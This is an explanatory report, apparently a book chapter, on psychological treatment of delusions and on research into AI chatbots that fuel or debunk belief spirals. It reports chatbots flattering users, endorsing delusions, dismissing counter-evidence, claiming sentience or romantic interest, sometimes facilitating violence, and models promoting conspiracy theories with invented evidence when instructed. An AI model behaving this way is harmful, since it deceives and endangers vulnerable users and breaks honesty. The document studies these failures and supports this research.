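The therapy has a modest effect on delusions by the end of treatment. *Cognitive behavioural therapy for the treatment of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Berendsen, Berendse and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. A positive figure favours the therapy, and a range that includes zero means the trials did not establish a difference.

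| Therapy compared with | When measured | Trials | Effect on delusions (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly usual care | End of treatment | 27 | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.51) |
| Usual care only | End of treatment | 13 | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.45) |
| Other psychosocial treatments | End of treatment | 8 | 0.15 (−0.12 to 0.42) |
| Usual care only | Follow-up within 12 months | 12 | 0.16 (−0.03 to 0.34) |
| Other psychosocial treatments | Follow-up within 9 months | 5 | −0.04 (−0.25 to 0.17) |

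An effect of 0.36 means that about 64% of treated patients end up better off than the average patient in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the treatment made no difference. The true effect may be smaller, because the smaller trials in this set reported larger benefits, which often happens when disappointing small trials go unpublished. Antipsychotic drugs have an effect of about 0.45 on hallucinations, delusions and similar symptoms, according to *A 6-month supported online program for the treatment of persecutory delusions*, but that figure is relative to a placebo, so the two aren't directly comparable.

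The therapy's advantage over other kinds of attention is less clear than its advantage over usual care. Varese, Sudell and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect modifiers of cognitive behaviour therapy in people with psychosis*, obtained individual patients' data from 53 trials. Compared with usual care, the therapy lowered overall symptom scores by about three points on a scale that runs from 30 to 210. They found no significant advantage over other psychosocial treatments, though they note that a similar recent analysis did. They also found no reliable evidence that age, length of illness, number of sessions or any other factor they examined predicted who would benefit.

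Metacognitive training is a less direct approach that teaches people about common errors of reasoning. *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, a review of meta-analyses, reports that three out of five found a significant benefit for delusions, but it grades all of that evidence as weak.

### The Feeling Safe trial

The most encouraging result comes from the British trial in which 41 patients began with complete conviction. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, recruited 130 people who had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months with at least 60% conviction. They randomly assigned 64 to Feeling Safe and 66 to befriending, in which a therapist offered sympathy and everyday conversation without confrontation. The same nine clinical psychologists delivered both treatments over six months,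 so better therapists alone could not explain a difference in results.

Patients in the Feeling Safe programme chose from modules on worry, sleep, self-confidence, voices, reasoning and "feeling safe enough". In the last module, which 56 of the 64 patients completed, they went into situations they feared without their usual precautions and saw what happened. Only one patient completed the reasoning module.

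| Outcome after six months | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Average conviction (at the start) | 49% (87%) | 60% (86%) |
| Conviction below 50%, which the trial counted as recovery | 32 of 63 | 22 of 63 |

After statistical adjustment, conviction was 10.7 points lower with Feeling Safe (plausible range 1.6 to 19.8). The difference in recovery rates was not statistically significant. Six months later, the difference in conviction had shrunk to 8.4 points and was no longer significant, though overall delusion severity was still lower in the Feeling Safe group.

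Freeman and colleagues describe these as the largest treatment effects yet seen for persistent delusions, and report an effect size of 0.86 for conviction. That figure is high largely because they divided the 10.7 points by the spread of scores at the start, which was narrow since the trial admitted only people with high conviction. Dividing by the much wider spread at six months gives about 0.34. The benefit is still notable, because most earlier trials compared therapy with usual care, while this one compared it with a strong alternative.

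The befriending group's results may matter more to families, because patients evidently did not need an argument to become less sure. Their average conviction fell by 27 points although the therapists never set out to change the belief. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since people who join a trial when they are most certain tend to be less certain later. The trial had no untreated group, so nobody can say how much the company itself helped.

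Patients in the Feeling Safe group also became more willing to accept that they might be mistaken, even though almost none of them did the reasoning module. Freeman now writes that therapists don't need to dispute a persecutory delusion directly. The therapist helps the patient build a competing belief, that they are safe enough now to do particular things, and lets it grow stronger alongside the old one.

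*Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, published in 2026, describes a German trial in which 94 patients either received 25 therapy sessions aimed mainly at their emotions and their beliefs about themselves or went on a waiting list. The therapy improved sleep, worry and self-esteem but did not significantly reduce delusions. Helping someone sleep better and worry less may therefore not be enough unless they also learn, in the situations they fear, that the harm they expect does not happen.

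### Motivational interviewing and LEAP

Two other methods aim to get a person to accept help without first giving up the belief. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing largely through work with heavy drinkers. The counsellor asks open questions, repeats back what the person seems to mean, and draws out the person's own reasons for changing. If someone says, "I know I should sleep, but I can't stop now," the counsellor asks about the need for sleep. The method suits people who are ambivalent about changing, such as Chad Nicholls, who kept working on his therapy chatbot through months of failed tests.

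Trials in psychosis have mostly tested whether the method gets people to take medication or use fewer drugs, so they provide little evidence of its effect on conviction. *Compliance therapy in psychotic patients* (Kemp and colleagues, 1996) found that an early version worked well in a small London trial. *Adherence therapy for people with schizophrenia* (Gray and colleagues, 2006) tested a similar treatment on 409 patients in four European cities and found it no better than health education. Barrowclough and colleagues (2010) combined motivational interviewing with cognitive behavioural therapy for 327 people who had psychosis and misused drugs or alcohol. The patients used smaller amounts of these substances, but their symptoms and hospital admissions did not improve.

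LEAP stands for listen, empathise, agree and partner. Xavier Amador, an American psychologist whose brother had schizophrenia, devised it for families and professionals dealing with someone who does not think they are ill. The listener repeats the person's view without correcting it, acknowledges the feelings that go with it, finds something they can both agree on, and works with them towards that. Amador expects the person to ask eventually, "Do you believe me?" He advises the listener to put off answering until the person really wants to know, then to apologise that the answer may hurt, admit that their own view could be wrong, and agree to disagree.

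The evidence for LEAP is thin. Paillot, Goetz and Amador reported in a 2009 conference abstract that it improved insight and motivation for treatment, but Amador invented the method. Both methods are more useful as a source of smaller goals. A man who will not discuss whether his physics theory is wrong may still agree to sleep before emailing it to a university.

### Non-collusive empathy

These approaches share a principle that *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls non-collusive empathy. It means acknowledging what the person is going through without agreeing with the false belief, then turning towards coping, safety and professional help.

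A woman might tell her brother that a chatbot has chosen her to warn humanity, that she has been awake for two nights and that people at work are staring at her. If he says, "That's insane," he denies the belief and ignores her exhaustion. If he says, "What a huge responsibility, no wonder they're staring," he sounds kind but accepts both the mission and the staring as facts. He could instead say: "You sound worn out, and it must be frightening to feel that so much depends on you. I don't think the chatbot chose you, but I can see how much this matters. Can I stay tonight, and can we ring your doctor in the morning?"

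"It must be frightening to feel that so much depends on you" describes her state of mind, but changing "to feel that" to "that" would grant that so much does depend on her. The brother also states his disagreement once, briefly, and moves on. A woman who hears agreement from a chatbot all day may take his silence for more of it, so he speaks up even though many clinicians wouldn't in a first conversation. If she asks him directly, he should tell her the truth, because she will trust him less if she finds out later that he was humouring her.

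Freeman offers similar wording for people who feel persecuted. The therapist says why the fear makes sense given what the person has experienced, and then what they are losing because of it. The therapist then makes a limited suggestion about the present, such as "It may be okay to visit the local café", and says what the person would gain if that turned out to be true. The person doesn't have to concede that the past danger was imaginary.

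Non-collusive empathy is an established clinical principle, but researchers have not tested it separately from the rest of treatment. Aquilina and colleagues cite the recordings from Rome in support of it, but those recordings show only that questioning can provoke defensiveness. Researchers have begun to test whether chatbots can manage this style.

### Advice to relatives

Clinicians now give relatives of people in chatbot spirals much the same advice. In 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'*, mental health experts said the first step is recognising that someone needs help, and the hardest and most essential step is approaching them with careful compassion. The article opens with a man it calls David, whose friend Michael asked on social media for a second opinion on a programming project. The code did not work. Michael then sent David thousands of pages of ChatGPT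 conversations and said he had found a critical flaw in humanity's understanding of physics.

David asked for more context, and they ended up discussing how anyone could know that ChatGPT wasn't lying. Both were reasonable. Michael had asked for a second opinion, so David could tell him the code failed without seeming to attack him. The question about ChatGPT also moved the conversation from quantum physics, which neither of them could settle, to how Michael might check what ChatGPT told him. Michael did not give up his belief right away, and David said it felt like talking to a cult member.

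Nobody has tested advice for relatives in this situation, so most of it has to come from the clinical work. A relative can ask to see the conversations, ask what worries or excites the person most, and find out how the person is sleeping and whether they have spent money or made plans. If the person shows any curiosity about a test, the relative can help set one up and ask the person to say beforehand which result would count against the belief. Debating the theory point by point is rarely worthwhile, because the person can paste each objection into the chatbot and come back with a page of answers.

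A relative who cannot discuss the belief can still keep the person company. The mother who sat at the top of the basement stairs while her son shouted was doing roughly what the befriending therapists did, though in much harder conditions.

A relative should get urgent medical help, rather than wait patiently, if the person is talking about suicide, has gone several nights without sleep, or is acting dangerously on the belief, as the patient with the acid was. The relative should do so even if the person feels betrayed by it.

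### What the therapy requires

The clinical results come from conditions that a family can't reproduce. Feeling Safe patients had an average of 19 sessions, about 20 hours in all, with psychologists who received weekly supervision and phoned or texted patients between sessions. Of the 130 people in the trial, 125 were taking antipsychotics. An American expert panel, cited in *Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia*, recommends four to nine months of therapy for people whose symptoms persist despite adequate medication.

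About half of patients offered the therapy in ordinary services refuse it, according to *A pilot validation of a modified Illness Perceptions Questionnaire*. In one large trial it describes, only 41% of the people assigned to therapy went on to the active techniques. They improved, while those who got little beyond assessment and relationship-building did slightly worse, though not significantly so. The people who went further may have been more open to change from the start. Trained therapists are also scarce, and *Intent to Understand the Meaning of Psychotic Symptoms During Patient-Psychiatrist Interactions* reports that even trainee psychiatrists seldom learn these methods. An online version of Feeling Safe, supported by a member of staff, could reach more people, but its trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Feeling Safer* (2024), lists the randomised trial as still recruiting.

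The patients in these trials also differ from many people in belief spirals. Feeling Safe excluded people whose psychosis came with a mood disorder such as mania, and it treated only persecutory delusions. Someone who feels persecuted has an obvious reason to accept help to feel safer. A man who believes he has overturned physics may be happier than he has been in years, so a therapist or relative has to find something else he wants.

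## Experiments in which an AI argues with a believer

A relative who debates a believer in a conspiracy theory often runs out of facts first. Large language models learn from text about most well-known theories, so they can answer whatever evidence a believer brings up. Many psychologists thought that people keep believing these theories because the theories satisfy a need, such as a wish for certainty. If so, facts should make little difference. Researchers could test that view with an AI that responded to each person's own reasons.

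### The 2024 experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a short statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The study continued only with people who rated their statement 50 or higher.

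The model then received the person's reasons and rating, along with instructions to talk the person out of the belief. The two exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls. The researchers contacted this group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return of the belief. Even if everyone who didn't respond to the follow-up had returned to their original rating, the difference would still have been 12.7 points. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that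 a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the published analysis used different screening rules from those in the paper, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers corrected their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, that September. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original version and may change slightly.

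Brendan Nyhan, whose early work popularised the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the basic result twice at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### Facts, tone and the identity of the speaker

To find out why these conversations work, *Just the Facts* tested eight versions on 1,297 people. Belief still fell when the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, which might have made them resist. It also fell when the model gave concise answers or offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that failed was the one in which the model tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

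That seems to conflict with the Feeling Safe trial, in which patients who had only friendly conversation also became less sure of their delusions. But a therapist's company over six months may help in ways that a few minutes of chat cannot. For a single conversation, the evidence suggests that presenting facts works better than building rapport.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. A conversation that addressed the person's own claim lowered confidence more than simply stating that the claim was incorrect. Tailoring the arguments to the person's values worked no better than tailoring the information.

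Dialogue can also work on a new theory, before there is much evidence to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* recruited 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Five turns of conversation with a model reduced these beliefs more than a fact sheet or an unrelated chat did. The effect was 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 in the first 2024 experiment.

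Researchers disagree about whether it matters that the speaker is an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. They also varied the model's tone between neutral and human-like. Neither change made a significant difference.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with British and American participants who believed conspiracy theories about Covid-19. Participants' confidence in the theories fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly twice as much when they thought they were talking to a person. It barely changed in the control group. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI found it less neutral and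 more of a threat to their freedom. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health is more personal than the subjects of most conspiracy theories, and that people may have become warier of AI since the earlier studies.

The evidence that people were persuaded more when told they were talking to a human is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, a check that didn't apply to the AI group. Those who remained in the human-label group may therefore have been easier to persuade. The question hardly affects what an assistant should do, since it can't honestly pose as a person.

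### The same models can strengthen false beliefs

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the model to lie. The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale.

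| Model and instructions | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Most of the models tested complied when the researchers told them to promote a theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14 points.

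The two less restricted versions of GPT-4o had no overall advantage when they argued for the truth, although arguing against a theory produced more very large changes in belief. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Both findings could apply to someone in a belief spiral, who is likely to trust the chatbot and use it constantly.

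Telling the AI to use accurate arguments removed about two-thirds of the effect of promoting a theory. Some of the remaining effect came from true but selective facts. An assistant could reinforce a man's belief that he has broken encryption in the same way, by telling him that amateurs have made mathematical discoveries before, which is true but has no bearing on whether his own formula works.

Users may find a chatbot's errors hard to notice in a fluent conversation. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State University study in which users placed more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was wrong. The researchers found that verification tools could make users more sceptical.

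The most useful result for belief spirals came from a correction after the main experiment. The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and the model then rebutted its false claims in a new conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its new high, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant was 49% sure at first that the government sprays chemtrails to control behaviour, 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and 10% sure after the correction.

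This is the closest experimental evidence that an AI can undo a belief it has encouraged. But the belief was only minutes old, and the participants had not arranged their lives around it. They also heard from both the researchers and the model that the earlier claims were false, whereas Micky Small had only ChatGPT's word for its first admission. Every misled participant received the correction in a fresh conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have been as convincing if it had retracted its claims in the original one.

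### The price of disagreeing

Users may stop using an assistant that disputes their beliefs. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found across 11 models that AI endorses users' actions more often than people do. It also reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how such agreement affects people.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model either to side with the participant or to find fault. Participants who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants also rated the agreeable version 9% higher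 for quality, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

Participants called the agreeable version objective or fair about as often as they did the other version. A person in a spiral may therefore say that the chatbot has been honest with them when it has only agreed with them.

The experiment probably overstates the drawbacks of tactful disagreement. The researchers told the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and they had no neutral version for comparison. An assistant can question a physics theory without condemning the person who proposed it. Tactful disagreement may still have some drawbacks, because Costello and colleagues found in their first two experiments that people rated the model that argued against a theory as more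 adversarial and its arguments as weaker. But in their pooled analysis of all four experiments, the model that argued against the theory was rated better, so it is unclear how general the earlier result is.

Stated intentions also don't show whether people would stop using the assistant. A user in a spiral has more reason to leave than someone discussing an old quarrel, because the assistant is disputing something they care about more, and another chatbot may agree with them.

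A warmer tone would not solve the problem by itself. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like. The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

### Guided re-examination after a breakup

Some people accept a chatbot that questions their beliefs, at least when those beliefs make them miserable. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults to one session with a chatbot called overit or to surveys alone. The session lasted about 20 minutes and had four phases. The chatbot first asked what had happened, then looked for a painful belief such as "I'll never find love again" and examined the evidence for and against it. It then offered other ways to understand the breakup and finally helped the person put into words what had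 changed.

Menzel and colleagues expected that a model told both to comfort the user and to challenge the belief would mostly comfort. They therefore ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on every turn. One run wrote the reply, using only the instructions for the current phase. The other read the last three exchanges and checked whether the conversation had reached certain milestones, including a challenge to the belief.

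Distress started at an average of about 35 points. After a week, it had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group. About a month after the session, the total falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points. The gap narrowed because the control group kept improving, so the chatbot may mainly have sped up a recovery that was already under way.

The trial measured participants' distress rather than how strongly they held their beliefs. It also didn't compare the method with an ordinary supportive chatbot, so the benefit might have come just from talking about the breakup, and nobody knows how much the second run contributed. Still, the method resembles the questions therapists ask in cognitive behavioural therapy, and it addresses a weakness of agreeable models. It would be harder to use with someone who enjoys the belief.

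### From a short debate to a belief spiral

The participants in these studies volunteered to talk, but in Boissin and colleagues' experiment, more than 40% of the people assigned to a conversation left before finishing. Someone in a spiral can leave just as easily, and can also tell the assistant to stop arguing.

A more serious difference is that the AI had no history with the believer. GPT-4 Turbo had not spent weeks endorsing a participant's conspiracy theory before arguing against it. In a spiral, the user can quote the assistant's earlier support for the belief back to it. The debunking experiments are therefore closer to Allan Brooks's consultation with Gemini than to ChatGPT's later admission. They offer good support for getting a second opinion, but much less for expecting the first chatbot to correct itself.

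Counterevidence may also be harder to find for beliefs in a spiral. Ballot and colleagues note that the most common topic in the 2024 study was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, for which a model can draw on decades of published rebuttals. There are none for a theory that a user has just invented. A model can check the mathematics or explain how chatbots produce text, but it has no comparable evidence about a soulmate from a past life. Boissin and colleagues also tested beliefs that experts reject but that involve no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. Confidence in those beliefs fell by only 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories, and pseudoscience is one of the most common themes in belief spirals.

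Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the effect was smaller when the theory was more important to a person's worldview. Among people who gave it the highest importance, belief fell by 5.8 points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 11.4. *Dialogues on Democracy* seems more hopeful because the strongest election deniers changed most, but people who start near the top of a scale also have more room to fall. Being very sure of a theory is also different from having made sacrifices for it, such as giving up a job.

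Even that comparison offers no guidance on mania or acute psychosis, which some people in spirals experience. These studies recruited members of the public for short online sessions, and someone who has hardly slept for a week is unlikely to sign up for one and finish it.

A belief that someone picks up in a few minutes may also affect their behaviour less. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Claude, Gemini and Grok made people much more sure of the theory but only slightly more willing to promote it publicly. By contrast, several people in the Stanford interviews about spirals had already publicised their ideas.

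People can become less convinced of a belief and still be in a spiral. Nearly three-quarters of the treated participants in the first 2024 experiment still rated their theory at or above the midpoint, and someone just below it is unsure rather than free of the belief. A user whose confidence drops from 90 to 73 might still spend all night talking to the chatbot. But a small drop could matter at the right time, because someone a little less certain may be more willing to hear from a friend the next day.

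### A study that would come closer

Researchers could test the missing step with a belief that does little harm. An assistant might spend a week overpraising volunteers' solutions to a puzzle, until they were confident they had found something new. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to hear the truth from the same assistant in the same chat, from that assistant in a new chat, or from a different model. If the first group changed their minds least, that would suggest the assistant's earlier praise, or the chat history, weakened its correction. A follow-up a month later would show whether the change lasted and whether people still trusted the assistant.

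For ethical reasons, researchers running such a study would have to exclude people at risk of psychosis, choose a belief that nobody would spend their savings on, and reveal the deception at the end, since revealing it in advance would spoil the test. These safeguards would keep the study mild, so its results would probably overstate how well a correction works in a real spiral, where the user has more to lose.

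A company could instead study its own users by randomly varying how its assistant corrects a false belief that the assistant has already endorsed. An ethics committee could hardly approve a control group in which the assistant kept agreeing, so the study could only compare one kind of correction with another. Consent would also be difficult, because asking for it would reveal that the company doubts the belief, and someone who is manic may not be well enough to give it. The researchers would also need clinicians on call, because Brooks had suicidal thoughts when his belief collapsed.

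## What chat logs show about how a spiral is kept going

In a belief spiral, the assistant has already endorsed the belief, which was not the case in the debunking experiments. Logs of real conversations show how that endorsement affects later replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Moore and colleagues, analyses the main collection of these logs.

### Nineteen people's conversations

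The collection contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of them were members of the Human Line Project's support group, and one of the 19 died by suicide. Where the records identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Two people's logs account for 48% of the messages, so totals for the whole collection depend heavily on those two.

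The researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user describing suicidal thoughts. A language model then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored how clearly the message showed each behaviour. To check the labels, team members rated 560 messages, three people to a message, without seeing the model's answers. Agreement among the raters was moderate to substantial (a kappa of 0.61). The model's agreement with the majority of raters was slightly lower (0.57).

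Most of the model's errors were false alarms. Half of the test messages were drawn at random from the collection, and on those the model applied 49 labels where the human majority would have applied 25. The published rates are therefore probably too high, though the error varies considerably between behaviours.

According to Moore and colleagues, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in about 29% of their messages, and users in about 15% of theirs. Part of that gap may be due to chatbots writing longer messages, which have more room for an endorsement. Even so, a user who was losing interest in the belief would probably have kept hearing about it from the chatbot.

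### Counter-evidence and long conversations

Several people left their spirals after something contradicted the belief, so how chatbots respond to such evidence matters. One user in the collection, who was discussing AI sentience, showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that argued against the idea. The chatbot dismissed this material and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others wanted to suppress. In another example, a first test failed to produce the expected factor of a number, and the chatbot replied that the idea could still be right because they were only in "Phase 1 of physical verification". ChatGPT had similarly explained away Micky Small's missing bench.

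The language model labelled 6,145 chatbot messages as explaining away counter-evidence, and 16 of the 19 people received at least five such messages. This count is among the least reliable in the study. None of the 20 messages used to test this label scored high enough to receive it, so the test can't show whether the 6,145 labels are right. Human raters also agreed about those 20 messages slightly less than chance would predict. Nobody counted how often counter-evidence came up, so the share that chatbots dismissed is unknown.

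The researchers also estimated how long conversations continued after each behaviour appeared, allowing for how far along the conversation already was. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. The two behaviours tended to occur together. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times as high as usual.

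These correlations could mean that declarations of love keep people talking, or that people who are already deeply involved are more likely both to declare love and to stay. Moore and colleagues leave both explanations open. Either way, someone who believes the chatbot loves them has to give up a partner as well as an idea to leave the spiral. A long conversation also leaves more endorsements in the context. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test that builds on this study's categories, found that several of the harmful behaviours became more common as the context grew.

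Some users carried the spiral into new conversations themselves, so a new chat was not a fresh start even without stored memory. Participants wrote elaborate coded messages to preserve the memory of "their" chatbot and to check that it was still the same one. One pasted a description of the chatbot's personality into successive conversations, revising it along the way. Another participant suspected that the chatbot had lied but stayed, writing that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

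The paper gives conflicting figures for how chatbots responded to violent thoughts. One passage says that they encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases. The chart caption and the researchers' summary put that figure at 33.3%, and say that chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The passage probably gives the figure for discouragement by mistake. The 33.3% is also unreliable, because it comes from only 82 user messages, and only two people sent five or more of them. When raters checked ten messages that the model had labelled as facilitating violence, they agreed with the label for only three. The paper also says in one place that all 19 logs contained romantic messages from users, and in another that 15 users expressed romantic interest. The 15 appear to be those who did so at least five times.

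Chatbots handled suicidal thoughts better, but still unreliably. Across 69 messages expressing such thoughts, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases. Someone whose belief has just collapsed may well take such thoughts to the chatbot they have been talking to for weeks.

### Four kinds of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta, Jared Moore and colleagues, uses almost the same set of messages to estimate how much one delusional message raises the chance of later ones. It separates the chatbot's influence on the user, the user's influence on the chatbot, and each one's influence on their own later messages. The researchers recorded only whether each message endorsed a delusion.

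For the chatbot's next message, the formula is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, and adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The starting level, α, applies when no earlier message in the conversation has endorsed a delusion. The remaining influence of the chatbot's own delusional messages is z₁, and that of the user's is z₂. Each β sets how strongly that influence counts. A second equation of the same form predicts the user's next message. Each z changes from one message to the next as follows:

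new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here u counts the new delusional messages from the influencing speaker, and λ sets how quickly their effect fades. The effect fades by one step with each message from the influenced speaker, and every z resets to zero when a new conversation starts. The table gives the average estimates, with half-lives measured in messages from the influenced speaker.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Fading rate (λ) | Half-life | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
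|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.5 | 1.09 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.4 | 0.39 |

Suppose a chatbot tells a user once that they have broken encryption. After n further messages, a fraction e^(−λn) of that statement's influence remains. Its influence on the chatbot's own replies (λ = 0.27) falls by half after about 2.5 replies and to a tenth after about 8.5. Its influence on the user falls by half in less than one user message and to a tenth after about 2.7. Both influences have the same initial strength, β, so they differ only in how quickly they fade.

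When the effect of each message fades slowly, the effects of successive messages add up. If a chatbot endorses the delusion in every reply, the accumulated influence on its next reply levels off at about 3.2 times the initial effect of a single message, compared with 0.7 times for its influence on the user. A user's message has a much larger immediate effect on the chatbot, but most of that effect fades within the next reply or two.

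The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest of the four on average, and in about a quarter of chatbot messages it raised the odds of another endorsement at least sevenfold. The user's influence on their own messages faded almost as slowly, so slow fading alone doesn't explain why the chatbot's total influence on itself was nearly three times as high. The chatbots also endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did, so they had more earlier endorsements to influence later ones.

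### What this means for mid-conversation recovery

Results from Mehta and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages matters more in spirals than sycophancy toward the user, which they point out gets most of the blame in public discussion. An assistant trained to resist a user's false claims could still repeat its own. Some researchers are trying to make models more consistent, which is normally desirable but could make a mistaken conversation harder to correct.

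The published averages can show how hard recovery might be. The table applies the formula to the next reply of a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion in every recent reply and then begins to answer accurately. The first case is a user who has not been repeating the belief, and the second is a user who has just restated it.

| Accurate replies in a row | Chance that the next reply endorses the delusion | Chance if the user has just restated it |
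|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 94% |
| 1 | 62% | 85% |
| 3 | 32% | 62% |
| 5 | 18% | 43% |
| 8 | 11% | 30% |

After one accurate reply, a chatbot is still more likely than not to go back to affirming the belief. ChatGPT's retraction after Small's first missed meeting was just as short-lived. A user who has been told for weeks that the belief is true will probably respond to a correction by restating it, which pushes the chatbot back towards agreement when it is most likely to relapse.

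These percentages illustrate the formula and are not measured relapse rates. The formula counts a frank retraction the same as an off-topic reply, since neither endorses the delusion. A retraction that stays in the context might keep the chatbot to its new position much better than the table implies. Mehta and colleagues did not model refusals or corrections, so their results can't show whether a correction makes the user less likely to repeat the belief. They recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a harmful reply, and researchers have since begun running tests that start mid-spiral.

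The four influences may also be less distinct than the table suggests. The estimates depend on timing. If delusional messages from the chatbot help to predict later ones from the user, the chatbot's messages may have caused the user's, but something else may have caused both. For example, a user might start by asking a chatbot to play a prophet. Each reply in that role would then seem to result from the previous reply, when the original request explained them all. Researchers could settle the question by varying a chatbot's replies at random, but that would mean deliberately reinforcing people's delusions.

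The labels could also exaggerate persistence. The language model had the three preceding messages as context when it labeled each new one, so an obvious delusion in one message may have made it more likely to flag the next. About a third of the user messages it flagged as delusional did not seem delusional to most human raters.

Assuming that influence disappears with each new conversation probably underestimates it, because stored memory and the coded messages that some users pasted in can carry it over.

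All the estimates come from chat logs that 19 people with severe episodes donated to a study of harm. Sharma and colleagues rarely found severe potential for distortion in the ordinary conversations they studied. A chatbot that has endorsed an odd idea only twice may be much easier to correct than the chatbots in these logs.

### Why good reasoning is not enough

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a careful person would notice what the chatbot was doing. It simulated a user who reasons perfectly by following Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives.

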